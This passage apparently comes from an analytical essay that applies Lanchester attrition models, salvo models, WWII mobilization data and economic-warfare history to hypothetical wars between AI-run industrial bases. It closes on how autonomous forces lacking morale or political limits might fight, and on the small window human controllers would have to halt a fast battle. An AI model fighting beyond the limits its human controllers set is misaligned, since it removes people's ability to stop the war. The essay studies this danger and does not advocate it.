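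Lanchester's equations do better on Iwo Jima, which American forces invaded in February 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites an R² of 0.99 for the square law, 0.94 for the logarithmic law and 0.90 for the linear law. Because these three incompatible laws all fit well, the battle is weak evidence for any one of them. It may also have suited the equations unusually well, since the Japanese garrison could not retreat or receive reinforcements.

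### The 3:1 rule for attackers

Soldiers plan by a rule of thumb that an attacker needs at least three times the defender's strength on each main line of advance. In *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, Liang and Zhong (2025) summarize criticisms that the rule doesn't make clear what counts as strength, has little evidence to support it, and lacks a rigorous derivation.

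If 3 to 1 is the break-even point, then cover, preparation and knowledge of the ground must make each defender nine times as effective as an attacker under the square law, or three times as effective under the linear law.

Liang and Zhong add random fluctuations to the square law and let each side give up after losing a set fraction of its force. If both sides tolerate the same fraction of losses, the break-even figure remains nine. If the attacker gives up after losing 30 per cent and the defender after losing 50 per cent, the figure falls to about 6.1 without the fluctuations. With them, the defender keeps an advantage even somewhat below that figure. These results show when the rule would hold in a square-law battle, but they are not evidence that real defenders are nine times as effective as attackers.

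Casualty figures from past land battles fit badly with the square law's prediction that a larger attacker should lose fewer fighters because it puts the defenders out of action sooner. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* cites a historical pattern in which attackers' casualties rise as the ratio of attackers to defenders to the power 0.685. By that formula, an attacker with a 3 to 1 advantage loses about 2.1 times as many fighters as one with equal numbers. If the number of defenders is the same, the risk to each attacker falls by about 29 per cent, so superior numbers may protect individual attackers while increasing their side's total losses.

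The rule concerns the ratio of forces at one place, and A's 3 to 1 advantage in output does not guarantee that ratio anywhere. If A spreads 300 machines evenly over ten sectors, B can leave 10 machines on guard and attack one sector with 90 against 30. B then has the 3 to 1 advantage, at least until A's other machines arrive.

### When the first salvo decides

Both of Lanchester's laws describe steady fire, in which the weaker side always has time to shoot back. MacKay notes that some battles are better treated as a series of separate exchanges, like salvos at sea. In 1995 the American naval analyst Wayne Hughes published a model of this kind for warships armed with missiles. Each ship fires a certain number of accurate missiles, shoots down a certain number of incoming ones, and can take a certain number of hits before it is out of action. For a salvo by B against A,

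A's losses = (missiles B fires − missiles A shoots down) / hits needed per ship

The losses cannot be less than zero or more than A's whole force. The same formula, with the letters exchanged, gives B's losses.

Suppose each machine carries four accurate missiles, one hit destroys it, and neither side can shoot missiles down. B's 100 machines can fire 400 missiles, more than enough to destroy A's 300 machines. If B fires first, A loses everything before it can reply, and if both fire at once, both forces are destroyed. Under the square law, B would have lost every machine and destroyed 17 of A's.

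If each machine can also shoot down one incoming missile, 300 of B's 400 missiles fail and 100 destroy their targets. A's surviving 200 machines then fire 800 missiles. B stops 100 of them, and the other 700 are more than enough to destroy its force. To win with the first salvo, B would now need six missiles per machine, because it must both exhaust A's defences and hit every target. A modest defence can thus restore the value of numbers, as long as it works as well against hundreds of missiles at once as against one.

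These examples assume that B knows where all of A's machines are and wastes no missiles on targets it has already hit. They also leave out A's factories, which might keep building machines after the first 300 are gone. But in the model, a smaller force can win without better machines if it has accurate weapons, can find its targets, and shoots first.

### From a certain winner to a chance of winning

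The basic attrition equations name a winner in advance, which real wars do not allow. A *contest success function* turns the two sides' resources into each side's chance of winning. A simple version gives A's chance as

p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

In this formula, A and B are the two sides' resources, p is a probability (not the exponent used for Kursk), and m measures how strongly resources affect the outcome. If m is 0, resources make no difference and each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning. As m rises, the richer side's chance approaches 100 per cent.

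| m | A's chance at 3 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 4 | about 99% |

If each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the combined fighting strength, the linear law would correspond to m = 1 and the square law to m = 2. This is only an analogy, because Lanchester's equations are deterministic.

The earlier bell-curve model also gives values of m. With all six factors included, m is about 1.7. Removing differences in skill, will and politics raises it to about 2.5, but if technology then varies widely, it falls to about 0.8. Nobody has measured m for a war between AI-run industrial bases, and whether better planning would raise it is a separate question.

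The formula does not specify what counts as a resource. *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* models fighting between human groups with a contest success function in which a group's effort is its relative number of fighters multiplied by their bravery. The model also has a term that can favour the attacker, who may catch victims helpless in an ambush, or the defender, who may know the ground better. Surprise and knowledge of the ground would have counterparts in machines, though bravery might not.

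### Armies of ants

Biologists have applied Lanchester's laws to animals that fight in groups, especially ants. Ants have no governments, wages or newspapers, so these studies partly test whether the laws depend on human society.

Lanchester's square law assumes that ten archers kill as many enemies a minute when they face 100 as when they face 40. But ants must touch an enemy to hurt it, and how often opponents meet depends on the size of both groups. *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals* (Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, 2003), a mathematical study, therefore proposes a more general model for fights between animals. Size and strength may also help an ant both to inflict injuries and to survive them, whereas a better gun doesn't protect the soldier who fires it.

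*Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* describes two extremes of group fighting. In one, the battle is a series of duels, and the larger group's extra members wait for an opponent. In the other, the extra members help gang up on isolated enemies. Individual ability may matter most in duels, while ganging up makes group size matter disproportionately. Biologists commonly associate duels with the linear law. Cerny (2018) traces that association to a 1993 paper by the biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge, although Dinges and MacKay both credit Lanchester with applying the linear law to ancient hand-to-hand combat.

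If the duel account is right, terrain should affect which army wins. Open ground lets a large army surround its enemies, while obstacles and narrow passages break the battle into smaller fights. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested this prediction in *Ant warfare*. They first pitted small armies of strong soldiers against large armies of weak ones in a video game, on simple and complex battlefields. They then staged battles between real ants, with small armies of large ants against large armies of small ones.

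Both stages supported the prediction. The full study, *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, found that investing in fewer, stronger soldiers worked better on complex battlefields in the game, and that the small armies of large ants also did better in complex surroundings. The ant results are stronger evidence than the game results, because the game's designers wrote its rules of combat.

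The experiment supports only a claim about the direction of the effect, not an exponent of exactly 1 or 2. For AI-run forces, it suggests that B should prefer to fight with a few strong machines among ruins, tunnels or forests, and A with many machines in the open. This difference might disappear if sensors and weapons could penetrate the cover.

### Which assumptions are about people

In these models, tomorrow's force is today's force minus losses plus reinforcements, which holds whether the fighters are soldiers, ants or machines. The exponents depend on how many fighters can find and reach a target at once, which is largely a matter of terrain, weapons and sensors. The ant experiment suggests that the exponents do not depend on the fighters being human either.

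The effectiveness coefficients depend much more on human behavior. In past wars they reflected training, fear, fatigue and command, as well as weapons. The ammunition record at Kursk suggests that adding soldiers did not reliably increase the amount of fire. Machines that always fire when they have a target might follow the equations more closely, though they could still run short of ammunition or lack a line of sight to the enemy.

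MacKay also supposes that fighting units become more effective as the number of support units per fighting unit rises. If effectiveness rises in direct proportion to this ratio, it is best to put half the force in support. If it rises only with the ratio's square root, the best share is a quarter. Machines need repair and ammunition but no cooks or hospitals, so their best share could differ from any human army's.

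The stopping rules also assume human fighters. Liang and Zhong's attackers withdraw after losing 30 per cent because someone decides they have had enough. A force without such a breakpoint could fight until its last machine is destroyed. The basic equations, which run until one side reaches zero, might then describe machines better than people.

The equations also assume that each side's effectiveness stays constant, which is untrue even of human armies. Lucas and Turkes found that no law with constant coefficients fitted the battles of Kursk or the Ardennes very well. Machines that could share a new tactic or install a new design within hours would change their coefficients faster than the armies in those battles did.

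A broader objection is that a war between states is rarely a uniform exchange of fire. Much of it consists of manoeuvre, blockade, waiting, and attacks on supplies and factories. MacKay says the basic model describes a constant mêlée, and suspects that where good records exist, they usually show a series of small engagements. The objection is sound against any attempt to predict a whole war from one equation, and it still applies if machines replace people. The laws are more useful for finding out which conditions would make A's numbers decisive.

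One such condition is the speed of the fighting, which matters as soon as the equations include production. Take the case in which A starts with 50 machines and B with 100, while A builds 60 a year and B builds 20. Let every machine destroy k enemy machines a year under the square law:

dA/dt = 60 − kB

dB/dt = 20 − kA

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows how A's lead, A − B, changes:

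d(A − B)/dt = 40 + k(A − B)

A's lead starts at −50, so it improves only if 50k is less than 40, which means k must be less than 0.8. At k = 0.5, A overtakes B after about two years and destroys B's last machine a little over two years later. At k = 1, A falls further behind, and B destroys A's last machine after 20 months. A has three times B's output in both cases, but at k = 1 it loses unless it can avoid battle while it builds up its force.

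## Mobilization, and whether a war lasts long enough for industry to count

An economy's output affects the fighting only after someone has turned it into weapons. No great power of the Second World War did this quickly. The table gives Harrison's estimates of the percentage of national income each mobilized, starting with the country that reached the highest share.

| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
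|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – |

The largest two-year rise was in the Soviet Union, at 44 percentage points between 1940 and 1942. Japan's share rose 43 points, but only from 1942 to 1944, when it was already losing. The largest rises elsewhere were 38 points in Britain, 31 in the United States, 29 in Germany and 15 in Italy. The Soviet figures use constant prices and the others current prices.

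B could match A's production of arms by raising its share from 20 to 60 per cent, which would take nearly two years at the Soviet pace. If B's share rose steadily over two years, B would build about 80 machines in that time, while A, still at 20 per cent, would build 120.

Some of the highest shares also depended on other countries' output. Harrison's earlier article, *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988), separates what each country used for war from what its own economy supplied. It uses a narrower measure of national income, which makes the shares larger. In 1943 the Soviet war effort used resources equal to 76 per cent of national income, and the Soviet economy supplied 58 percentage points of that. Germany also used 76 per cent, but supplied 60 points itself and took the rest from conquered territory.

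### What limits mobilization

People have to eat, even in a total war. Price Fishback writes in *The Economics of the Second World War* that the United States stopped making cars, civilian housing and most household durables, and rationed meat, petrol, shoes and sugar. After allowing for shortages and poorer quality, Americans consumed less per head throughout the war than in 1940. Poor countries had less to cut, and when their factories switched to weapons, they had fewer goods to sell to farmers, who then sent less food to the towns. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, finds that economic development explains most of the variation in mobilization across both world wars.

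Labour ran short too. By the last year of the war, 18 per cent of the American labour force was in uniform and another 22 per cent was making munitions. The average factory week had grown from 38 hours to 45. The United States had started with an advantage, since 9.5 per cent of its civilian workers were unemployed in 1940 and could take war jobs without leaving other work.

Factories also needed time to change products, and Christopher Tassava notes that many American executives resisted conversion because they feared losing customers to competitors that kept making civilian goods. American production of combat munitions took about three years to rise from a low level to near its peak. Measured in 1944 prices, it was $1.5 billion in 1940, $4.5 billion in 1941, $20 billion in 1942 and $38 billion in 1943.

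Administrative mistakes wasted some of that time. By the middle of 1942, American agencies had signed war contracts worth more than the national product of 1941, and it took eighteen months to settle which agency controlled what. The Soviet government also needed about eighteen months. By the end of 1941 it had multiplied weapons output, but it was running short of steel, coal, electricity, transport and food for the workers. German officials guarded their own domains so closely that industrial capacity and potential workers stood idle even at the height of the war.

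With no households to supply, an AI-run industrial base could put everything beyond its own upkeep into war. It could move a robot from laying pipe to assembling missiles by loading new software, if the robot had suitable hands and tools. No owner would hold back from war production to protect a market. Better planning might prevent mistakes like the American over-ordering, but even a near-optimal planner would have to learn how a new production line behaves.

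Energy, materials, machine time and transport would still limit mobilization. A furnace can melt only so much steel in a day, and a press made for truck panels can't shape a turbine blade. Ore has to travel from the mine to the smelter. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) points out that complex factories often take more than a year to build, and that building them in weeks would cost far more and probably require new technology.

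Modern missile production gives some idea of how much of the delay in making weapons is due to humans. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, by Mark Cancian and Chris Park, gives the schedule for a typical American cruise missile order. The government takes six months to sign a contract, the first missile arrives 36 months later, and the rest of the batch takes another 11 months. An AI-run industrial base could skip the contract. It could also shorten the 36 months, since such delays come partly from queues of other customers' orders and the need to hire workers. Nobody has measured how much delay would remain if only the physical work took time.

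Lifting the human limits would not in itself favour either side. If upkeep took 10 per cent of output, A could build 270 machines a year and B 90, which is still 3 to 1. But in the Second World War, the peak share of output devoted to war ranged from 23 per cent in Italy to 76 per cent in Japan, a difference large enough to cancel a threefold advantage in output. Between two AI-run bases, that difference would largely disappear, unless one side chose to arm less than it could.

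### Growth or arms

Either side might have a good reason to arm less, because it could use its output to grow instead. Suppose A knows that war will come at time T and wants as many machines as possible by then. If its base doubles every d years when it reinvests everything, its growth rate is

g = ln 2 / d

A unit of output spent on arms now gives A one machine. The same unit reinvested raises annual output by g units. If s years remain before the war and A spends the extra output on arms, it gains gs machines. Reinvesting is therefore better while gs is greater than 1, and A should switch to arms when

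s = 1/g = d / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 d

Before that moment reinvestment is worth even more, because A can also reinvest the proceeds. The best plan is thus to put everything into growth and then everything into arms, with no mixed phase. One can check this by writing the number of machines as a function of s, with Y₀ as A's starting output:

W(s) = Y₀ × 2^((T − s)/d) × s

The derivative is zero at s = d / ln 2, which is the maximum.

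Forethought roughly estimates that the first doublings of an automated robot economy would each take about a year. By analogy with rats and fruit flies, it suggests that the doubling time, d, might eventually fall to weeks or days. For A, which starts at 300 units a year, the rule gives the following results.

| Doubling time | War begins in | A switches to arms | Machines if A grows first | Machines if A arms at once |
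|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years | 17 months before | 5,100 | 1,500 |
| 1 week | 5 weeks | 10 days before | 98 | 29 |

In both cases, growing first gives A about 3.4 times as many machines. If retooling takes extra time, A must start that much earlier. With six months of retooling, a base that doubles every year would end up with about 30 per cent fewer weapons. A base that doubles every week would lose 26 doublings in the same six months, so it would have to keep some arms factories ready or design its machines to switch quickly.

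The rule assumes that the enemy won't attack before the expected date. Suppose that both industrial bases double every year and that B knows A's plan. A will stop growing after 3.56 years, when it will have no machines but will be able to build about 3,500 a year. If B plans to attack at that moment, it should switch to arms after 2.11 years, which will give it about 625 machines when A has none. Ignoring losses, A would need 2.4 months to catch up. If B can wreck A's factories in that time, A can't use its greater capacity to build an army.

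With a doubling time of one week, A would catch up in 34 hours. An attack that took a week to reach and destroy A's factories could therefore succeed against the slower-growing base but fail against the faster one. Rapid growth makes waiting less dangerous only if A can catch up before B reaches and destroys its factories. If B's weapons can cross the distance in an hour, B may have enough time to do so within those 34 hours.

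A could keep a guard by spending 10 per cent of its output on arms from the start. In the case of yearly doubling, it would then have about 390 machines when B attacked, and its capacity would be 22 per cent lower than without the guard. Under the square law, B's 625 machines would still beat them unless A's defenders were about 2.5 times as effective. A larger guard would be safer but would slow growth further, and the right size depends on how early B might attack.

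A technological lead could provide the time instead. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that a country a year or two ahead in advanced AI could put off building dangerous robot armies while its rivals were still well behind, but that distrust might push it to build them once rivals drew close. In the model, the leader can grow most safely before anyone else can attack effectively.

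Germany made something like B's choice in the 1930s. From 1935 to 1939 it produced as many munitions as all its future enemies combined, and it bought weapons suited to immediate campaigns. Its opponents invested more in capacity for later production. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* cites an estimate that American government investment raised the economy's productive capacity by as much as 50 per cent. In 1943 the United States alone made almost three times as many munitions as Germany, by value. Germany's plan could have worked only if it had won before then.

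### War potential and forces in being

Klaus Knorr, who studied the economics of military power, used the term "war potential" for a country's capacity to produce armed strength. He developed the idea most fully in *The War Potential of Nations* (1956). A country's forces in being are the troops and weapons it already has. A country can have great war potential and weak forces in being, as the United States did in 1940. Its war potential matters in a war only if the war lasts longer than it takes to turn that capacity into arms.

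The First World War was almost too short for American industry to count. The United States entered in April 1917, nineteen months before the armistice. It had the world's largest economy, but according to *Industrial Mobilization*, it mobilized its industry so badly that its ground and air forces fought largely with French and British munitions.

Under the attrition equations, a battle may end before factories can deliver reinforcements. Suppose again that B opens the war with 100 machines and A with 50, and that each machine destroys k enemy machines a year under the square law. If neither side receives reinforcements, B destroys A's last machine after 0.55/k years. When k is 1, that takes 6.6 months, and any factory that needs longer than that to deliver its first machine is too late for the battle. When k is 12, it takes 17 days. Automation would shorten the time needed to build weapons,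 but it might also raise k. In the salvo model, the battle can be decided even faster, before any factory could respond.

A could lose its first army without losing the war. B would still have to reach A's factories, and A might be able to move or hide them. In 1941 the Soviet Union evacuated much of its specialized arms industry eastward while its armies retreated. Harrison credits the evacuation with saving the industrial plant that later war production depended on. Some of the evacuation went ahead on local initiative, without permission from Moscow. An AI-run industrial base might move its factories better than people did, or worse if the factories depended on one power grid that could not move with them.

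### Ukraine and Iran

Russia failed to take Kyiv in the first weeks of its February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the fighting has gone on for years since, long enough for new production to matter. Cancian and Park describe missiles that the Biden administration ordered for Ukraine and that manufacturers were still producing and delivering in 2026. Those missiles would have arrived too late for a war that lasted a few months.

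Ukraine is a much weaker test of whether the larger economy wins. Russia's economy is many times larger than Ukraine's, but the combined economies of Ukraine's backers are many times larger than Russia's. The backers have committed only a small part of their output, and they spread it thinly. For example, the manufacturer of the American Patriot interceptor makes about 650 of the latest version a year, half of them for the United States, while Ukraine and 17 other countries also need supplies. The backers' unused war potential does little for Ukraine, however long the war lasts.

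The 2026 war on Iran began with a much shorter campaign, in which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and bombed for 39 days before a ceasefire. American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles. The manufacturer had recently been making fewer than 200 a year. Cancian and Park expect the United States to take until late 2030 to replace the missiles, and they see time rather than money as the problem.

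Factories could hardly affect a 39-day campaign when missiles take about three years to arrive. The campaign relied mostly on existing stocks and drew them down. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) reports that the United States had 410 SM-3 ship-launched interceptors before the war and used between 130 and 250. Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026) reports the Pentagon inspector general's estimate that the war had cost $33.4 billion by the end of June, two thirds of it for munitions. Ynet's *US acknowledges for first time that war in Iran caused weapons shortage* (2026) says the inspector general's report also mentions "strategic inventory gaps" and production bottlenecks.

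Iran refilled its stocks faster than the United States could. It rebuilt its missile arsenal during an eight-week truce, probably with Russian-made weapons, according to intelligence assessments in Bloomberg's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026). Buying weapons an ally already has is faster than making new ones, so a side with small factories and a well-armed ally can recover before a side with large factories.

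Faster targeting did not bring the US war with Iran to a quick decision. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In July, American forces bombed southern Iran for another two weeks. In early August, *With Iran, Trump Says Fighting Is Off and Talks Are On* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) described fighting and talks that kept stopping and restarting. After six months the war was still unresolved, and Iran kept its leverage over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz despite its military losses, according to *6 Months Into The Iran War* (Raufoglu). The two sides were still negotiating in November, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026).

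Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, are right that the side with far greater resources had not got its way against Iran. But they also argued in July that Iran was dictating the terms of peace, which is hard to reconcile with the losses it had suffered, and the negotiations were still open four months later.

The shortage of missiles is well documented, but the claim that it stopped the Americans is a guess. *The Pause Over Iran Is a Supply Problem* (2026), a commentary by Imran Khalid, attributes the pause in late July to the shortage. Cancian and Park had judged that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible course of this war, and that the danger was a later war in the Pacific. By November, Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026) found some stocks in good shape and a few critically short.

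Automated targeting probably moves the bottleneck from finding targets to replacing missiles. A force that finds targets faster can use up its missiles faster, and then it must wait for factories that still work at the old speed. Even after it hits a thousand targets, the enemy's leaders still decide whether to give in. An AI-run industrial base would automate the factories along with the targeting, which could remove the wait for missiles. But if the opponent has no leaders who might give in, the attacker has to destroy the opponent's capacity to fight, which may take longer than forcing a human government to negotiate.

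### Attacks on the economy itself

Economic warfare weakens an enemy by cutting off or destroying what its war production needs. If B can't match A's factories, it may try to wreck them. The world wars suggest that this is harder than it looks. The economist Mançur Olson explained the difficulty by substitution, the replacement of a scarce good with something else, and Harrison's chapter in *The Economics of the Second World War* sets out his argument.

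In 1943 American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's ball bearings. German war production barely changed, although analysts had expected a severe blow because tanks and aircraft need bearings. Many German machines used ball bearings where plain ones would do, so engineers switched those to plain bearings and kept the remaining ball bearings for uses that required them. Managers also moved workers and equipment from less important industries to rebuild the lost capacity at scattered sites.

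Olson's *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) applies the same reasoning to food in Britain. Before the Second World War, Britain got nearly two thirds of its calories from abroad. By 1942, food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first months of the war. But farmers doubled the wheat harvest between 1939 and 1943, and the average person still ate about 2,800 calories a day, down from 3,000 before the war. Olson concluded that particular uses of a good are necessary, rather than the good itself. For example, a rich country eats some of its grain as bread and feeds some to animals for meat, and it can give up much of the meat.

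Olson therefore distrusted input-output tables as a guide to bombing. In these tables, every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so losing half of one input halves the output of every industry that depends on it. Binder's estimate of how fast an automated economy could grow starts from a table of this kind. Anyone who used the same table to choose targets would probably overestimate the damage.

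Substitution has limits, and Germany reached them with oil. It was already using synthetic fuel from its own plants in place of natural oil. Allied bombers attacked those plants in the summer of 1944, and in August Germany also lost access to Romanian oil. By the Ardennes offensive in December, German plans depended on capturing Allied fuel. The bombing worked because it repeatedly cut off most of the supply and because Germany had already used its main substitute.

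A highly optimized industrial base might reach such limits sooner. The slack that saved German war production in 1943 was partly waste, which a good planner would remove. Suppose that A uses 100 tonnes of a scarce metal a year, 60 of them where a common metal would do nearly as well. If B destroys half the supply, the remaining 50 tonnes still cover the 40 that A needs. But a near-optimal planner might already have replaced the other 60 tonnes to cut costs. The same attack would then leave 20 tonnes for uses that need 40, and production of everything that depends on them would halve.

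But a planner that expected an attack would optimize for protection as well as efficiency. Stockpiling the 40 tonnes would take fewer resources than stockpiling the 100, and the planner could also spread production over many sites and design machines that accept several materials. A base with little slack would suggest that its planner had valued efficiency over safety or misjudged the danger. Harrison adds that blockade and bombing often made civilians angrier and so more willing to accept substitutes, but an AI-run base would not need that anger to adopt them.

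A growing economy can also absorb damage by cutting investment. If A spends 150 units a year on arms and 150 on new factories, and B's attacks reduce its output by 100, A can keep spending 150 on arms by cutting its investment to 50, though it will then grow more slowly. A gets the most weapons by switching entirely to arms for the last 1.44 doubling times before the war, but this leaves it the least room to absorb damage because it has no investment left to cut.

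Fast growth also repairs damage. An industrial base that loses half its capacity regains it in one doubling time if it reinvests everything. Just to stop A from growing, B would have to destroy half of A's base every doubling time, which is every year at Forethought's first estimate and every week at the faster one. To reduce A to B's size in one attack, B would have to destroy two thirds of A's base.

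### War between stars

Distance lengthens all these delays, and the distances between stars are extreme. In the interview with Patel, Shulman first argues that distance should help the defender. Nothing can travel faster than light, and getting close to that speed takes enormous energy. At such speeds, an attacking craft may explode if it hits a grain of dust. An attacker can therefore bring only a small part of its strength against a defender that can use whatever is already there.

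Suppose that A controls three stars and B controls one. If both spend the same share of their output on the war, A can exceed B's strength at B's star only if more than a third of A's effort survives the journey as fighting power. If 1 per cent survives, A can win by putting all its output into the attack only if B spends less than 3 per cent of its output on defence. The resource ratio matters, but losses in transit can easily outweigh it.

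However, the length of time the winner could hold a star favors attacking. A star gives out its energy over billions of years, and Shulman doubts that anyone could easily speed this up, because hydrogen fusion is so hard to achieve outside a star. The defender therefore has a huge store of energy but can use only a little of it in any one century. In Shulman's example, an attack uses a thousand years of a star's output, and the winner then holds the captured star for a billion years. The winner gains a million times the energy spent, so even a one-in-a-million chance of success would be enough to break even. An attacker that cares about the distant future might accept terrible odds and wasteful methods.

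If the defender could drop its star into a black hole and quickly extract most of the usable energy, it could spend that energy on fighting and leave the attacker little worth taking. This would turn the star's war potential into actual forces, but the defender would sacrifice its own future. Whether threatening to do this would deter an attack depends on technology that nobody has, and Shulman does not claim to know whether stars would be worth attacking.

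## Fighting without morale or political limits

Most wars end while the losing side could still fight. Germany signed the armistice of 1918 while its armies were still in France and Belgium, and Japan surrendered in 1945 when it still had millions of soldiers. The attrition equations run until one side has nothing left, so they leave out the decisions to stop fighting that ended both wars. If AI-run forces never made such decisions, A's threefold output might be a larger advantage than it would be between human states.

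Machines might lack some, but not all, of the things that stop people from fighting. *Morale* is the readiness of soldiers and workers to carry on through danger and hardship. A battalion that runs away has lost it. A *breakpoint* is the level of loss at which a force stops fighting although it still could. Poor morale can lower the breakpoint, as can a commander's judgment that the battle is no longer worth winning. *War-weariness* is the decline in a country's willingness to continue as losses and expense mount over months or years. A *political constraint* is a limit that leaders, or the people they answer to, set on a war's aims, cost or methods. It can apply from the first day and even when morale is high, as when a parliament caps military spending at 5 per cent of output.

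### When human forces stop fighting

War games and simulations often assume that a force gives up once it has lost a set fraction of its people. In *Decision in Battle*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Helmbold (1971) compared this assumption with the historical record.

Losses were usually modest where both sides could withdraw. In half of the open battles between 1618 and 1905 for which Helmbold gives figures, the harder-hit side lost less than 12.5 per cent of its force. In 98 per cent of the open battles, it lost less than half. Helmbold calls annihilation "quite rare" except where retreat is impossible, and even trapped defenders normally surrender before they are wiped out. Exceptions include the Alamo and islands such as Attu, Eniwetok and Iwo Jima, where the defenders lost 97 to 100 per cent.

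Losses may be modest when a unit breaks, but they vary widely. Helmbold reproduces data from Dorothy Clark's 1954 study of infantry battalions, covering 30 occasions on which a battalion broke off an attack to reorganize or defend itself. The battalion's casualties over the last three days ranged from 3 to 33 per cent. Clark called the idea of a specific breaking percentage "a gross oversimplification". It is also hard to tell when a unit has broken. According to a passage published by The Dupuy Institute, the order to withdraw may come hours after a collapse, or a commander may pull out a unit that could have held for much longer.

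Helmbold therefore tested a looser theory, in which each side's breakpoint is a random draw from a range that applies to every battle. The theory also assumes that the two sides' losses have the same fixed relation in every battle. For example, if the attacker has lost 5 per cent by the time the defender has lost 10 in one battle, the attacker cannot lose 10 per cent while the defender loses only 5 in another. But in the records of 1,080 battles, the loser typically suffered about twice the winner's percentage of casualties, whichever side had attacked. The theory fails because no fixed relation can produce that result both when the attacker wins and when the defender wins.

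This result shows that at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which one. Losses may still influence the decision to stop, and a theory that let the exchange of losses vary from battle to battle might fit the data better. Helmbold's evidence also concerns battles, and a country can lose many battles before it gives up a war.

### What breakpoints do to A's advantage

Suppose A has 300 machines and B has 100, all equally effective, and they fight under the square law. The table shows how the battle ends for different levels of tolerance.

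| A gives up after losing | B gives up after losing | Winner | A's losses | B's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | never | A | 17 (6%) | 100 (100%) |
| never | 30% | A | 9 (3%) | 30 (30%) |
| 5% | 30% | A | 9 (3%) | 30 (30%) |
| 5% | never | B | 15 (5%) | 65 (65%) |

In the last row, A stops fighting with 285 machines left. The difference between 300² and 285² is 8,775, and subtracting that from B's 100² leaves 1,225, or 35². B therefore wins with 35 per cent of its force, although A still has about eight times as many machines.

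A's low tolerance for losses makes it lose the battle only if B will accept losing 65 per cent, which few human forces have done when they could retreat. If neither side had a breakpoint, A would win that battle too. Removing morale therefore strengthens the larger side when that side was less willing to accept losses. If A would already accept losing 6 per cent, it wins in any case, but against an opponent that never gives up it loses 17 machines instead of 9, and the opponent loses its whole force instead of 30 machines.

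Tolerance for losses matters more in a closer fight. If B's machines are five times as effective as A's, A can still win, but it must accept losing a third of its force. If A gives up after losing 30 per cent, B wins with 29 machines left.

Machines without fear might still retreat. *Analysis of unit breakpoints in land combat* (Adkins, 1975) treated an infantry company's withdrawal as its commander's rational decision, and a near-optimal planner could make the same decision. In the battle between equally good machines, B destroys about 9 of A's machines while losing its first 30, but fewer than 2 while losing its last 30. If those last 30 could escape, B would usually do better to save them for an ambush or combine them with new production. It should sacrifice them only if delaying A was worth more than the machines.

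A near-optimal planner would also stop fighting at a different point from a human army, because it would ignore past losses and consider only future ones. Suppose that victory is worth 12 machines to A, and that B will fight to the end. If A would lose 17 machines in winning, it should not start the battle. But if it has already lost 10 of them, it should continue, because it would lose only 7 more. Under the square law, the stronger side's remaining losses fall as the battle goes on. Unless A learned something new, it would therefore have reason to give up at the beginning or not at all, whereas the usual breakpoint models have forces give up as their losses mount.

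### People as the limit on the scale of war

Gubrud's claim that people, more than materials, limit the scale of war draws partly on the Cold War. According to *Nanotechnology and International Security*, the world's nuclear stockpiles peaked in the mid-1980s at close to 50,000 weapons. Gubrud estimates that the superpowers could have produced several times more without an intolerable burden on either.

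But the paper's explanation is that neither superpower had a reason to build more weapons. Automation would remove fatigue and disobedience, which Gubrud also discusses, but it would not make a useless weapon worth building. An AI-run industrial base might therefore, like the superpowers, leave much of its capacity out of a war if extra weapons would not improve its position.

Automation would not remove politicians either. Gubrud doubts that the leaders of a democracy would start an unprovoked war against a large rival, even one that had lost its nuclear weapons.

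In the running example, a political constraint limits the mobilization share. If voters hold A to 5 per cent of its output while B mobilizes 60 per cent, A builds 15 machines a year and B builds 60, four times as many, although B's economy is a third the size of A's. If both sides mobilized the same share, A would again build three times as many as B.

War-weariness takes longer to have an effect. Suppose that A starts by building 60 machines a year and B builds a steady 20. If A's voters halve its production each year, it builds 60, then 30, then 15. Ignoring losses, B's total catches up after about six years. B could win by surviving until then, but this wouldn't work if A were a machine that kept building 60 a year.

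In both examples, A gains from losing its limits because it was the more restrained side, as the United States was in Vietnam. It is less clear that large economies are generally the more restrained side. Italy, for example, mobilized far less of its income in the Second World War than Britain or the Soviet Union did. If B were the more restrained side, removing the limits from both would help B.

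### What might replace morale

An AI that feels no fear or fatigue could still have values that limit how it fights. If A wants to capture B's factories intact, every factory it destroys makes victory less valuable. If A's designers gave it a strong aversion to killing people, B could exploit that by putting its factories in cities, much as a human enemy might exploit public opinion.

Human controllers could also impose a breakpoint. If they order A to stop after losing 15 machines, A has a 5 per cent breakpoint, even if its machines would otherwise fight on. But the order has to arrive before the battle ends. Suppose that B never gives up and each machine can destroy one enemy a month. A loses its fifteenth machine after about seven days and destroys B's last after about ten and a half, so the controllers have more than three days to intervene. If each machine can destroy one enemy an hour,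 they have about seven minutes. In a fast battle, they would have to program the limit in advance.

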